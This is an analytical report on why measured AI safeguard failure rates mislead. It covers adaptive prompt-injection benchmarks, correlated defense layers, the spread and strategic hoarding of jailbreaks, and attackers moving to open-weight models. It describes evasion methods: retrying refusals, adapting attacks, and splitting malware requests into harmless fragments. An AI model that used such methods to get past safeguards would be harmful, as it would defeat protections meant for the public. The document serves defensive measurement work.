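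Dingeto and Leeney (2026), in *AgentRedBench*, measured separately how much attackers gain from repeating an attack and from adapting it. Their benchmark tests agents that work with business services such as Gmail and Salesforce. They ran the same 96 scenarios in three ways: a single attack, up to three tries of that same attack, and up to three tries in which the attacker wrote a new attack using feedback on why the last one had failed. Repeating the attack raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points, and adapting it added another 8.3.

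The 8.3 points amount to eight scenarios, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −4 to +21, so adaptation may have contributed nothing in this experiment. Three attempts also leave little room for learning. A static test that tries each attack once will still understate how often even an attacker who retries without learning can succeed, because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time.

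The guard model may also have done well against the optimized requests partly because the attacker got less feedback from it. The search program could test every candidate attack against the faster safeguards, but the guard model was too slow for that, so the program tested against it only occasionally. Real attackers face similar limits if a service responds slowly, charges for each request or bans accounts that fail too often.

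Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, studied services that send each request to one of several models, and measured how often a model notices a planted instruction. An attacker who can see which model will answer can choose an approach for each model instead of using one for all of them. Choosing per model cut the rate at which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 noticed the instruction by 19.6 percentage points. The other models' rates did not change, but they had no room to fall. The researchers chose the approach on one set of runs and measured it on another, so lucky runs could not inflate the result.

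Noticing an instruction is only one step toward preventing harm. Bhatti and Vaddina also estimated what would happen if the service handed the task to a fallback model whenever the first model noticed something. The same attack raised the estimated harm with some fallback models and lowered it with others. So a change in one component's failure rate may not show whether the whole system has become more or less dangerous.

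A new attacker can change a safeguard's measured failure rate without studying the safeguard. Dingeto and Leeney trained a classifier on attacks written by two of Anthropic's models. It missed 1 of 133 (0.8%) further attacks by the same two models, but 14.5% of the attacks written by an OpenAI model and 10% of those by a Google model, neither of which had contributed to its training. The samples also differed in other ways, so the change of attacker may not explain the whole increase.

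### Which cases went into each test

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing safeguards on a small Qwen model and recorded the success rate of the most successful attack against each. These rates averaged 21.7% in static tests and 41.8% in adaptive ones. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the static tests used 420 cases and the adaptive tests used 40, which the researchers had selected because they were vulnerable.

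The 20-point difference therefore mixes the effect of adaptation with the effect of choosing cases that were easier to attack. A safeguard that lets through 21.7% of 420 static attacks fails on about 91 cases. If most of the 40 cases were among those 91, static attacks might also have succeeded more than 41.8% of the time on them. Finding out how much of the gap comes from adaptation would require running both kinds of attack on the same 40 cases.

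Reporting the highest of several rates adds a smaller distortion. Suppose six attacks each have a true success rate of 30%. If each is tested on 40 cases with independent results, the highest measured rate would be about 39% on average, by chance. The effect is much weaker with 420 cases. Bhatti and Vaddina avoid it by using separate runs to choose the attack and to measure its success rate.

Comparisons within one set of cases are safer. He, Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen model to check each planned action against what the user had asked for. The success rate of static attacks not used in training fell from 33.3% to 4.2%, a factor of about eight, while that of an adaptive attack fell from 57.5% to 27.5%, a factor of about two. A developer who tested only the static attacks would have overestimated the improvement against the adaptive attack by a factor of about four.

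Training a model on one kind of adaptive attack does not necessarily protect it against others. When the researchers added such attacks to the training data, the model resisted that kind better, but the success rate of an unfamiliar kind rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Their final safeguard, trained on a deliberately varied set of attacks, kept the success rate of each of the six adaptive attacks below 10%.

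AgentRedBench also has a selection effect, because its developers drafted 1,731 scenarios and kept only scenarios in which an attack had at least partly succeeded against one of Anthropic's models. On the final 215 scenarios, attacks on eight unguarded models succeeded between 32% and 81% of the time. Dingeto and Leeney treat these rates as upper bounds and trust the ranking of the models more.

### Layers that miss the same attacks

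Developers often stack safeguards and hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first layer lets through 100. If the layers fail independently, the second catches 90 of those, and 10 (1%) get past both. If both layers miss exactly the same attacks, all 100 get through, as many as with one layer alone.

Multiplying the two failure rates is therefore valid only if the layers fail independently. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula. If the layers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same inputs, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then

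share that gets past both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, both miss 1% + 9% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, more than five times the 1% for independent layers. The second layer is still worth having, but it reduces misses much less than multiplying the two rates suggests. Reliability engineers allow for correlated failures in backup hardware too.

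Layers can fail together even if they work in completely different ways, because some requests are easier to get answered than others. Suppose a fifth of attackers' requests are easy to get answered, and each layer misses 45% of these and 1.25% of the rest. Each layer then misses 10% overall. Even if the layers fail independently within each group, 4.1% of all the requests get past both.

To test whether safeguards fail on the same requests, Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards separately, three times each, and compared which of the 100 requests got through. An attack tends to succeed on the same requests each time it is run, so they used repeated runs against the unprotected model as a baseline. Those runs had a correlation of 0.62. Correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding the guard model, which blocked nearly everything. No pair had a correlation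 detectably higher than the baseline. Most of the overlap came from differences in how hard the requests were.

This doesn't make the layers independent, and the 0.62 can't go into the formula because the formula assumes both layers receive the same input. Here the attacker prepared a different input for each safeguard. One layer might stop an input that defeats another. But an attacker who faces both layers can look for inputs that defeat both, so a low correlation in a static test may not hold against such an attacker.

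The direct solution is to attack the assembled stack. When Alotaibi and Ahmed did so, attackers succeeded more often than expected from measuring each layer separately, in every comparison precise enough to show a difference. The stack also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% expected from the separate measurements.

### What an adaptive result bounds

If an adaptive test breaks 82% of cases, attackers with the same access and budget can break at least that many. Better methods or more attempts may break more, as the rise in MELON's failure rate to 90% shows, and failing to find an attack never proves that none exists. AttriGuard's failure rate stayed at 6.6% when the limit rose to 500 attempts, which is good evidence about that search program. But the guard model's failure rate rose from 3% to 19% under a different attacker with a much smaller budget, so a flat result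 for one attacker is weak evidence about how another will do.

The result is a lower bound on what attackers can achieve, but real attackers may achieve less if they have less access. He, Zhu and colleagues gave their attacker the user's exact task and a view of the safeguard's decisions, and they consider such an attacker unlikely in the real world. The bound also applies only to the cases tested. Extending it to other cases reintroduces sampling error. Four breaches in 61 cases could come from a true rate as low as about 2%.

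A failure rate measured against adaptive attackers therefore needs to be reported with the attackers' budget, knowledge and methods. AttriGuard's failure rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash is 6.6% against an automated attacker with full knowledge of the safeguard, 200 attempts per case, and the methods available in March 2026. For human testers, the budget would be hours of expert work. A new attack method published a month later could raise the rate even if the safeguard didn't change.

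## Why do misuse rates change over time even when the safeguard does not?

If a developer leaves a safeguard unchanged for a year, it will treat any given input in December as it did in January, but the number of harmful successes could still be many times higher. That number depends on how many people attack, which inputs they choose and what they can do with the answers, and the developer controls none of these. The number the developer knows about can also change as reviewers get better or worse at noticing them.

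### How techniques spread

In 2023, someone who wanted a jailbreak could copy one from JailbreakChat. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes this website, which ran from early 2023 to 2024 and collected universal jailbreaks, prompts that work across a range of harmful requests. People uploaded prompts, which went online after a brief check. Other users voted for the prompts that worked and against those that failed, and the site ranked prompts by net votes. Littlewood and colleagues had suggested that an owner might see a steady breach rate if every newcomer began with the same obvious attempts. On a site like this, newcomers instead begin with the prompts that have worked best for earlier users.

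*Do Anything Now* (2023) traced how groups of similar jailbreak prompts moved between platforms. The groups generally appeared first on Reddit or the chat service Discord and reached websites 23 days later on average, so a developer who watched only websites would have seen them late. From September 2023, more of these groups appeared on websites, where people had begun to offer language models packaged with jailbreak prompts as a service.

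When a jailbreak spreads, it can raise both the number of attempts and the share that succeed. Suppose a jailbreak works half the time and nothing else gets past the safeguard. While few people know about it, attackers use it in 20 of their 10,000 attempts a month, which results in 10 breaches. Then it reaches a popular website. Monthly attempts double to 20,000, and 2,000 of them use the jailbreak, which results in 1,000 breaches. The share of attempts that succeed has risen from 0.1% to 5%, and the number of breaches has grown a hundredfold.

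More elaborate methods spread too. In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used its model Claude to carry out cyberattacks largely autonomously. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 attackers in every class the company investigated, including lone individuals, had used the same method. Anyone can now download software that reproduces much of the original setup. The investigators knew what to look for after the first case, so the method may be less common among attackers they haven't found.

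These studies show where and when a technique appeared, but not how many more attacks followed. Researchers have measured that in software security. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) studied zero-day attacks, which exploit a software flaw before anyone has disclosed it publicly. They had records of the programs downloaded on 11 million computers running Symantec security products. Once a flaw was public and Symantec had identified malicious files that exploited it, they could search the old records for those files. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and for 15 of the 18 flaws they had reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers.

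After a flaw was disclosed, the number of attacks using it rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, depending on the flaw. Vendors usually release a patch on the day of disclosure or soon afterward, so attacks surged just as the software was becoming safer for anyone who installed the patch. The factors are rough, because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections after it. That change in method could explain a doubling, but hardly a rise of several thousand times.

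A surge in the use of a jailbreak may be shorter than a surge in attacks on a software flaw. Computer owners install patches separately, and 58% of the antivirus signatures linked to the 18 flaws were still detecting attacks when the study ended. A developer that runs its own model can update the safeguard for all users at once after it learns about the jailbreak. Nobody can update every copy of an open-weight model this way, since users have downloaded their own.

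### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

Developers can read public forums too, which gives attackers a reason to keep quiet. One group of prompts in *Do Anything Now*, called "Anarchy", took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit and 109 days to reach websites. To avoid detection, its users had asked one another not to post the prompts publicly. An attacker might go further and leave a good jailbreak unused until a more capable model makes it more valuable.

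A 2026 essay, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, offers a simple model of that choice. A jailbreak has a half-life of h months, meaning that its chance of still working halves every h months. It may stop working because the developer improves a classifier, because someone else finds and reports it, or because it fails on newer models. The chance that it still works after d months is therefore 2^(−d/h). Meanwhile, models become more capable, with a doubling time of T months. The essay assumes that using the jailbreak is worth one unit today, two units after one doubling, three after two doublings, and so on, which is 1 + d/T. The expected value of waiting d months is

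V(d) = 2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/T)

Waiting pays as long as the jailbreak gains value faster, in proportion, than it risks being lost. The proportional gain per month is 1/(T + d), which shrinks as d grows, while the risk of loss stays at (ln 2)/h. The two are equal when

d = h/ln 2 − T

and this is the best delay, or zero if the result is negative. For T the essay uses 4.3 months, which is roughly how long it currently takes for the length of the tasks AI models can complete to double, as measured by the evaluation organization METR.

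| Half-life | Best delay | Chance the jailbreak still works by then | Expected value compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | The same |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |

The attacker should wait only if the half-life is longer than T × ln 2, or about three months. The answer therefore depends heavily on the half-life, which the essay does not estimate for jailbreaks. Its only comparison is an estimate that software exploits have a median life of about five years. With that half-life, the formula gives a wait of almost seven years.

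The answer is just as sensitive to how value grows with capability. The essay includes the caveat that value might level off or grow faster than the model assumes. If value doubled whenever capability did, V(d) would become 2^(d/T − d/h), which has no peak. An attacker would then wait forever if the jailbreak's half-life were longer than 4.3 months, and would not wait at all if it were shorter. If value instead stopped growing after the first doubling, the best delay for a 12-month half-life would be 4.3 months rather than 13.

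The formula also assumes that the attacker uses the jailbreak only once. In practice, someone could use it sparingly now and still have it later. With a 12-month half-life, waiting is worth 1.9 times as much as using the jailbreak today. If the attacker has a better than 47% chance of using it today without revealing it, using it both now and in 13 months is better than only waiting. Impatience also shortens the delay. An attacker who values money a year from now at half as much as money today should act as if the half-life were 6 months, and wait 4.4 months.

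In this model, misuse by many attackers can surge even if the safeguard stays the same. Suppose they all count value from the same starting date, and all have jailbreaks with a 12-month half-life. Someone who finds a jailbreak in month 6 could already get 2.4 units from it, so there is proportionally less to gain by waiting, but the best time to use it is still month 13. Anyone else who found a jailbreak before month 13 would also hold it until then, and anyone who found one later would use it immediately. The developer would see little misuse for a year and then a sudden surge. In reality, half-lives would differ, so the surge would be more spread out.

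This model is not evidence that anyone is hoarding jailbreaks. The essay's author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are, but cites no case. Logs can't show whether they are, because unused jailbreaks don't appear in them. The nearest evidence is two anecdotes about software exploits that Bilge and Dumitras mention. Someone released the Witty worm in 2004, less than 48 hours after the flaw it exploited was disclosed, which led to suspicions that its maker had held back a working exploit until a patch was about to reach users. In 2011, the exploit file used against the security company RSA also went to 15 organizations in the two weeks before the flaw was disclosed, apparently to get as much use out of it as possible. Both cases fit the idea that attackers hurry when they expect an exploit to expire soon, but only the Witty case suggests hoarding.

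### New attackers and better-equipped ones

A more capable model can attract people who did not previously bother with AI, even if its safeguard is as hard to defeat as before. In the essay's example, an attacker can make $100 by getting a model to exploit software flaws, and $200 once the model's capability has doubled. If getting past the safeguard takes $150 worth of work, only the later model is worth attacking.

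These newcomers may also be more skilled than existing attackers. The essay argues that many security experts don't try to jailbreak current models because the models are too weak for their purposes, and that these experts could produce much stronger attacks than the public ones. Suppose 1,000 casual attempts a month succeed 1% of the time, causing 10 breaches. If specialists add 100 attempts that succeed 20% of the time, they cause 20 more. Attempts rise by only 10%, but breaches triple and the measured failure rate rises from 1% to 2.7%.

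Attackers can also become better equipped without becoming more skilled. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Google's threat analysts find criminals and state-sponsored groups increasingly using AI to automate and scale up their attacks. In May 2026 Google announced that it had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped to develop. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thinks that finding it early may have prevented this. Anthropic's September report describes a politically motivated hacker, several profit-seeking criminals and a state espionage operator who each kept up campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. If so, a larger share of breaches now ends in harm, because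 fewer attackers get stuck on the next step.

It is harder to tell how many of these attackers would have been active without AI. Anthropic points out that opportunistic criminals were scanning the internet for weak systems before they had AI. Some of the growth in misuse may come from established criminals using AI models for work they already did, which would raise a developer's misuse rate without increasing the total number of attackers.

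Attackers also improve in professional testing. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that a team at the UK AI Security Institute broke one model in about ten minutes with a public attack it already knew, but needed over seven hours to break another model released six months later. Safeguards had improved a lot, but Davies adds that the team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress. The seven hours therefore reflect the team's skill at the time, and the same people might break the same model faster a year later. These were tests, though, and many real attackers have less time and expertise.

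### More detection, more cases

If attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and the developer detects 5% of them, it can report 50 cases. If it detects 20% of the same number the next year, it will report 200, four times as many, even though attackers did the same thing in both years. Reported cases can also fall while attempts rise. If attempts triple to 3,000 in the third year, but attackers learn to hide and the developer again detects only 5%, it will report 150 cases, a quarter fewer than the year before.

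Detection can also change the apparent mix of attackers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They see this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the increase.

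A fairly modest change in detection could explain the whole rise in the share of riskier accounts. In the first half of the year there were about 50 accounts at medium risk or higher for every 100 low-risk ones, and in the second half there were about 128. The share would have risen about as much, with no change in the attackers, if the chance of a riskier account being caught and included in the analysis had risen by a factor of 2.5 relative to the chance for a low-risk account.

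Guru and colleagues also report that requests for help with building tools such as malware became less common, while requests for help with listing accounts on a network and extracting data automatically became more common. People do these things after they have broken in. This shift supports the view that behavior really changed, but the evidence comes from the same 832 accounts and is open to the same doubt. Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users. If the new classifiers work, that alone could make the share of risky accounts rise again next year.

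A developer can estimate how much misuse it misses by having staff pose as attackers, much as Littlewood and colleagues proposed with their "tame" attackers. If the developer's monitoring catches 20 of 100 of these test accounts, the detection rate is probably between 13% and 29%. If it also catches 200 real attackers, the true number of attackers is between about 700 and 1,500. This wide range covers only the kinds of misuse that the staff thought to imitate.

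### What developers' threat reports count

AI companies' threat reports are the main public record of the misuse they find. OpenAI's reports are mostly case studies. The newest, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026), covers one Russian and one Iranian influence operation. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters of banned accounts that probably originated in China, but does not give the number of accounts in either.

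The evidence about harm in these cases can be thin. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam that was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The main evidence was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not verify their claims. OpenAI also notes that the "fragmentary nature of the evidence" makes scams hard to compare, and that attackers may use several companies' models in one operation, so each company sees only part of it.

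According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, or about two a month. This rate measures how quickly OpenAI finds, investigates and writes up networks, so it might well double if the company doubled its team of investigators. Networks also differ greatly in size, so 40 of them could represent very different amounts of misuse.

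Google draws on a wider range of evidence, which makes a rate even harder to define. The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines investigations of break-ins at other companies, activity on Gemini, and research by Google's analysts. The November edition (2026) covers misuse of both Gemini and other companies' tools, and describes attackers moving from simple prompts to teams of AI agents that work autonomously. Dividing the cases Google found on victims' networks by the number of attempts on Gemini would give the wrong rate.

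Anthropic's September report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical. They therefore can't be used to calculate a misuse rate, because a year with twice as many notable cases could have had less misuse overall.

Only one misuse case in the same report involved Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and it was illicit distillation (using a model's answers to train another model). Anthropic attributes the lack of malicious cyber activity on these models to strong safeguards. That may be right, but attackers may also have had less access to these models, or may have gone undetected. Estimating an upper limit on the failure rate with the rule of three also requires the number of attempts, and zero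 breaches in only 30 attempts would still allow a failure rate of about 10%.

The analysis of 832 accounts comes closest to providing a denominator. In that sample, 69% of accounts used Claude to develop tools such as malware. However, the 832 are a subset that Anthropic chose because it had enough detail about them, and it does not say how many accounts it banned in total. Dividing by the number of banned accounts would still not give the share of attempts that succeed. An account is also not the same as an attacker. In one of Anthropic's September cases, a criminal spent about three weeks attacking other organizations with an AI access key stolen from a victim, so the misuse ran through somebody else's account.

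None of these case numbers is therefore enough to calculate a misuse rate. A developer would have to publish how many accounts it screened and banned in each period, keep the same definition of misuse throughout, and estimate how many cases it missed. This would give the share of accounts involved in misuse, but the developer would need to count attempts separately to measure how often the safeguard fails.

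The reports are still useful for showing what attackers do, because a single well-documented case proves that a method exists, whether it is rare or common. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes how the Russian operation set up a fake research center and recruited people in Latin America who apparently had no idea whom they were working for. Much of what the center published was the recruits' own original research, so a detector that looks only for AI-written text would have missed it.

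Comparisons within a sample can also help investigators decide where to look. Guru and colleagues found that the number of techniques an account used was only weakly related to its risk score. A better sign of a high score was whether the user wanted help moving between computers inside a victim's network. The 54 accounts that wanted this help had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample.

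Testers can also add each newly reported method to their tests as another of Bishop and Povyakalo's classes. But they can't work out each class's weight from the threat reports, because the weight depends on how often attackers use that class.

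## What happens to the figures when attackers switch to weaker models?

After a refusal or a ban, an attacker can try another company's chatbot, or download an open-weight model and run it where no developer can see what they do. Criminologists call it displacement when offenders move to another target or method because the first has become harder to use. Displacement distorts a developer's failure figures. Attempts made elsewhere drop out of the developer's count, even if they succeed. The people who stay may also be more skilled than those who left, so the failure rates before and after displacement describe different groups of attackers.

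### What one developer's logs leave out

Suppose 1,000 people each try once to misuse a developer's model, and 10% succeed. The developer then strengthens its safeguard. In response, 700 of the 1,000 switch to a less protected model, where half succeed. Of the 300 who stay, 5% succeed.

| | Attempts | Share that succeed | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, developer's model | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
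| After, developer's model | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| After, less protected model | 700 | 50% | 350 |
| After, both models | 1,000 | 36.5% | 365 |

The developer can truthfully report that successful misuse of its model fell by 85%, even though total successful misuse across both models more than tripled. If a rival company runs the other model, the 350 successes may appear in that company's logs, but no developer will have logs of them if the attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers.

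More successes don't necessarily mean more harm, because the other model may also be less capable. Let w be the harm done by an average success on the weaker model, as a fraction of the harm done by one on the stronger model. Measured in successes on the stronger model, the total harm after the change is

15 + 350w

The total harm equals the original 100 when w = 85/350, or about 24%. If a success on the weaker model does a tenth as much harm, the new safeguard halves the total to 50. If a success on the weaker model does half as much harm, the total rises to 190.

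Some of the 700 may give up instead of moving. If only 170 move, 85 succeed elsewhere and the total is back to 100, even if the two models are equally useful. The total depends on the product of w and the share of leavers who move. If half of them move and each success there does half as much harm, the total is about 103, so the developer's work has barely changed it.

The overall failure rate also depends on which attackers stay. Suppose the original 1,000 were 700 casual users, who succeeded 4% of the time, and 300 specialists, who succeeded 24% of the time. Together they had 100 successes (28 + 72), a failure rate of 10%. If the casual users leave and an improved safeguard cuts the specialists' success rate to 5%, a drop of almost four fifths, the developer's overall failure rate only halves, from 10% to 5%. If the specialists' rate instead fell to 12%, half its original level, the overall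 rate would rise from 10% to 12%. The change in the mix of attackers can therefore hide an improvement in the safeguard. An increase in harm can also go unnoticed, because the developer's figures leave out attempts made on other models.

The mix could also shift the other way. Running a large open-weight model takes hardware and some expertise, so the specialists might switch first. If all 300 switched and the casual users stayed, the failure rate would fall from 10% to 4% without any change to the safeguard.

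Displacement can also bring a developer more attackers. If a rival tightens its safeguards and 500 of its attackers switch to a developer whose safeguard stops 90% of them, that developer's breaches will rise from 100 to 150. The release of a good open-weight model may instead draw attackers away from all closed models, which people can use only through their developers' services. A developer that updated its classifier that week would probably attribute the drop in breaches to the update.

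### Hijackings after metal detectors

Game theorists have modeled how attackers choose among targets, but the best measurements of displacement come from terrorism and ordinary crime. US airports introduced metal detectors in 1973. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, the economist William Landes found far fewer hijackings over the next three years. Landes studied only hijackings, so he could not show whether terrorists had switched to other kinds of attack.

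In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) examined six policies using quarterly data on several kinds of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. They used vector autoregression to predict the number of attacks of each kind from the recent numbers of every kind, which can detect a rise in kidnappings that tends to follow a fall in hijackings. They also used intervention analysis to estimate how far each series shifted when a policy began. They found strong evidence that some kinds of attack substitute for one another. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but other hostage-takings and assassinations increased. The University of Alabama article describes the substitution into kidnappings and similarly complex attacks as roughly one for one.

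Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism and found only seven evaluations with at least a moderately strong design. Five covered airport security. On average, hijackings fell by 6.3 per period (usually a quarter), and other attacks rose by 6.8. When they pooled all the airport findings, the average effect was a fall of 0.96 events (95% confidence interval −2.91 to +1.00), which they could not distinguish from zero.

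That pooled figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It averages separate findings rather than counting all attacks before and after. The findings also overlap, since one study could count a killing as an assassination and another could count it as an attack with deaths. Four of the five studies drew mainly on the same chronologies of terrorism, and at least one of Enders, Sandler and their colleague Cauley worked on each of those four. Lum and colleagues describe their pooling as illustrative. On CrimeSolutions, its website rating crime-prevention practices, the US Justice Department warns that the results may not apply to airport security today because they come mostly from 1968 to 1988.

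CrimeSolutions still rates airport screening as "Promising" for reducing hijackings, and the evidence on hijackings alone supports that rating. Researchers could detect terrorists switching to other methods because the chronologies listed many kinds of attack. An AI developer's record of its own failures is narrower, like a list of hijackings, so it would not show attackers switching to another developer's model.

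### Ordinary crime moves less often

Terrorists with a political cause may be unusually determined to find another way. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. Many evaluations checked for more than one kind of displacement, such as crime moving to nearby streets or offenders switching to other kinds of crime, so the review had over 570 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of those observations. In 27%, crime also fell in places or against targets that the project had not covered, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

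The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks these results down by type:

| Type of displacement | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| To another place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| To another kind of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| To another target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| To another tactic | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| To another time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

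Displacement and diffusion are evenly balanced only when the observations of place are included. Among the other 300 observations, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in 17%. Switching AI models is closest to a change of target, and trying a new jailbreak is closest to a change of tactic. Displacement was more common than diffusion in both categories, although the numbers are small.

These percentages are shares of observations, not of crimes, so they don't mean that 26% of offenders moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* says that two reviewers independently recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement, and recommends treating the figures as a general guide. In 13 evaluations that allowed a comparison of amounts, displacement to other places was on average smaller than the reduction in crime. This matches the cases in the worked example where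 total harm falls.

Whether offenders move depends largely on how motivated they are, how familiar they are with the alternatives, and how near those alternatives are. In an example from the Center's guide, a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket when the local one tightens its security. Career criminals are more likely to look for new opportunities and learn the skills they need.

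Switching to another AI model is much easier than travelling to another supermarket. Most chatbots accept the same plain-language requests, so users have little to learn before switching, although the work needed for a jailbreak differs between providers. Displacement therefore seems more likely than in the average crime-prevention project. However, many people who ask a chatbot for something harmful are probably acting on impulse or curiosity, and some will stop at the first refusal. If 600 of the 700 people who left in the worked example gave up and 100 moved, there would be 50 successes elsewhere and 65 in total, fewer than the original 100. But if those 100 people were professionals, each of their successes might do several times as much harm as the average success did before.

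The guide also warns that displacement can be undetectable, because offenders may move to an area with no available data or to crimes that are harder to discover, such as internet fraud. The 26% figure could therefore be too low. Attackers who move to open-weight models can be just as hard to trace.

Some diffusion of benefits is plausible for AI. When OpenAI banned several groups of hackers in 2025, it shared identifying details with other companies, which could have led to bans there too. We can only guess how often that happens and whether it outweighs displacement.

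### Attackers who changed models

The most direct case of displacement in AI comes from February 2026, when OpenAI reported that it had banned a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user had asked the model to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on such operations, and these reports suggested that the campaign eventually went ahead without OpenAI's model. The wider effort involved at least hundreds of staff and used locally run AI models, especially Chinese ones.

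In a count of OpenAI's failures, the planning request is a success for the safeguard, even though the campaign apparently took place. However, the status reports don't establish that another model did the planning. The organization had run many earlier operations, and its staff may have known how to plan one without AI.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it was increasingly finding attackers who seemed to use several AI models. In 2024 it had disrupted an influence operation it called "A2Z". In 2025 Anthropic disrupted an operation on its own models and published a description that allowed OpenAI to link it to the same actor. The operators may have moved to Anthropic's models because OpenAI banned them, or they may have used both companies' models all along.

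Other cases are less clear. A group of Chinese-language accounts asked ChatGPT how to use the Chinese model DeepSeek to automate more of their work, apparently mass phishing, but OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead or with which model. A Russian operation called "Stop News" returned to ChatGPT after OpenAI and other companies disrupted it, and had it write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video generators. Counting this as a departure would be wrong, because the operation was using ChatGPT again alongside other tools. A third network, which OpenAI tentatively linked to China, kept posting on X after losing its ChatGPT accounts. Another model or people could have written those posts.

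Attackers can also change methods without changing models. After ChatGPT refused a Russian-speaking malware developer's direct requests, the developer asked for pieces of code that were harmless on their own and probably assembled them elsewhere, though OpenAI says it could not verify what happened outside ChatGPT. A count of how often the model answered clearly malicious requests would miss this misuse, even though OpenAI's logs contained every message.

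These cases show that some attackers use more than one company's models, and that some continue after a refusal or a ban. The claim that stronger safeguards caused them to switch is an inference. Only the Japanese case includes a refusal followed by signs that the attackers carried out the same task without the model. None of the cases gives the share of attackers who move, stay or give up, so there is no measured figure to compare with the 700 in the worked example. Threat reports are also unlikely to include someone who gave up after one refusal.

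### How much a displaced attacker loses

The other unknown in the example is w, the relative harm from a success on the weaker model. It depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares their scores on a common index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights in November, and it will grow daily until a better open-weight model comes out. Amazon Ergo, the leading US open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

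Measured lags are somewhat longer for cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's data and reaches a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3.

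Safeguards hardly hindered UK AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber and risky biology tasks it was given by the nonprofit SaferAI. The 50% success rate in the worked example may therefore be too low for someone who switches to an open-weight model. If all 700 got help, there would be 715 successes, and the break-even value of w would fall from 24% to 85/700, or about 12%.

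Switching can also make attempts cheaper. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 71 times for the price of one Opus run, although DeepSeek didn't get as far in each run. The 700 people who leave might then make many more than 700 attempts.

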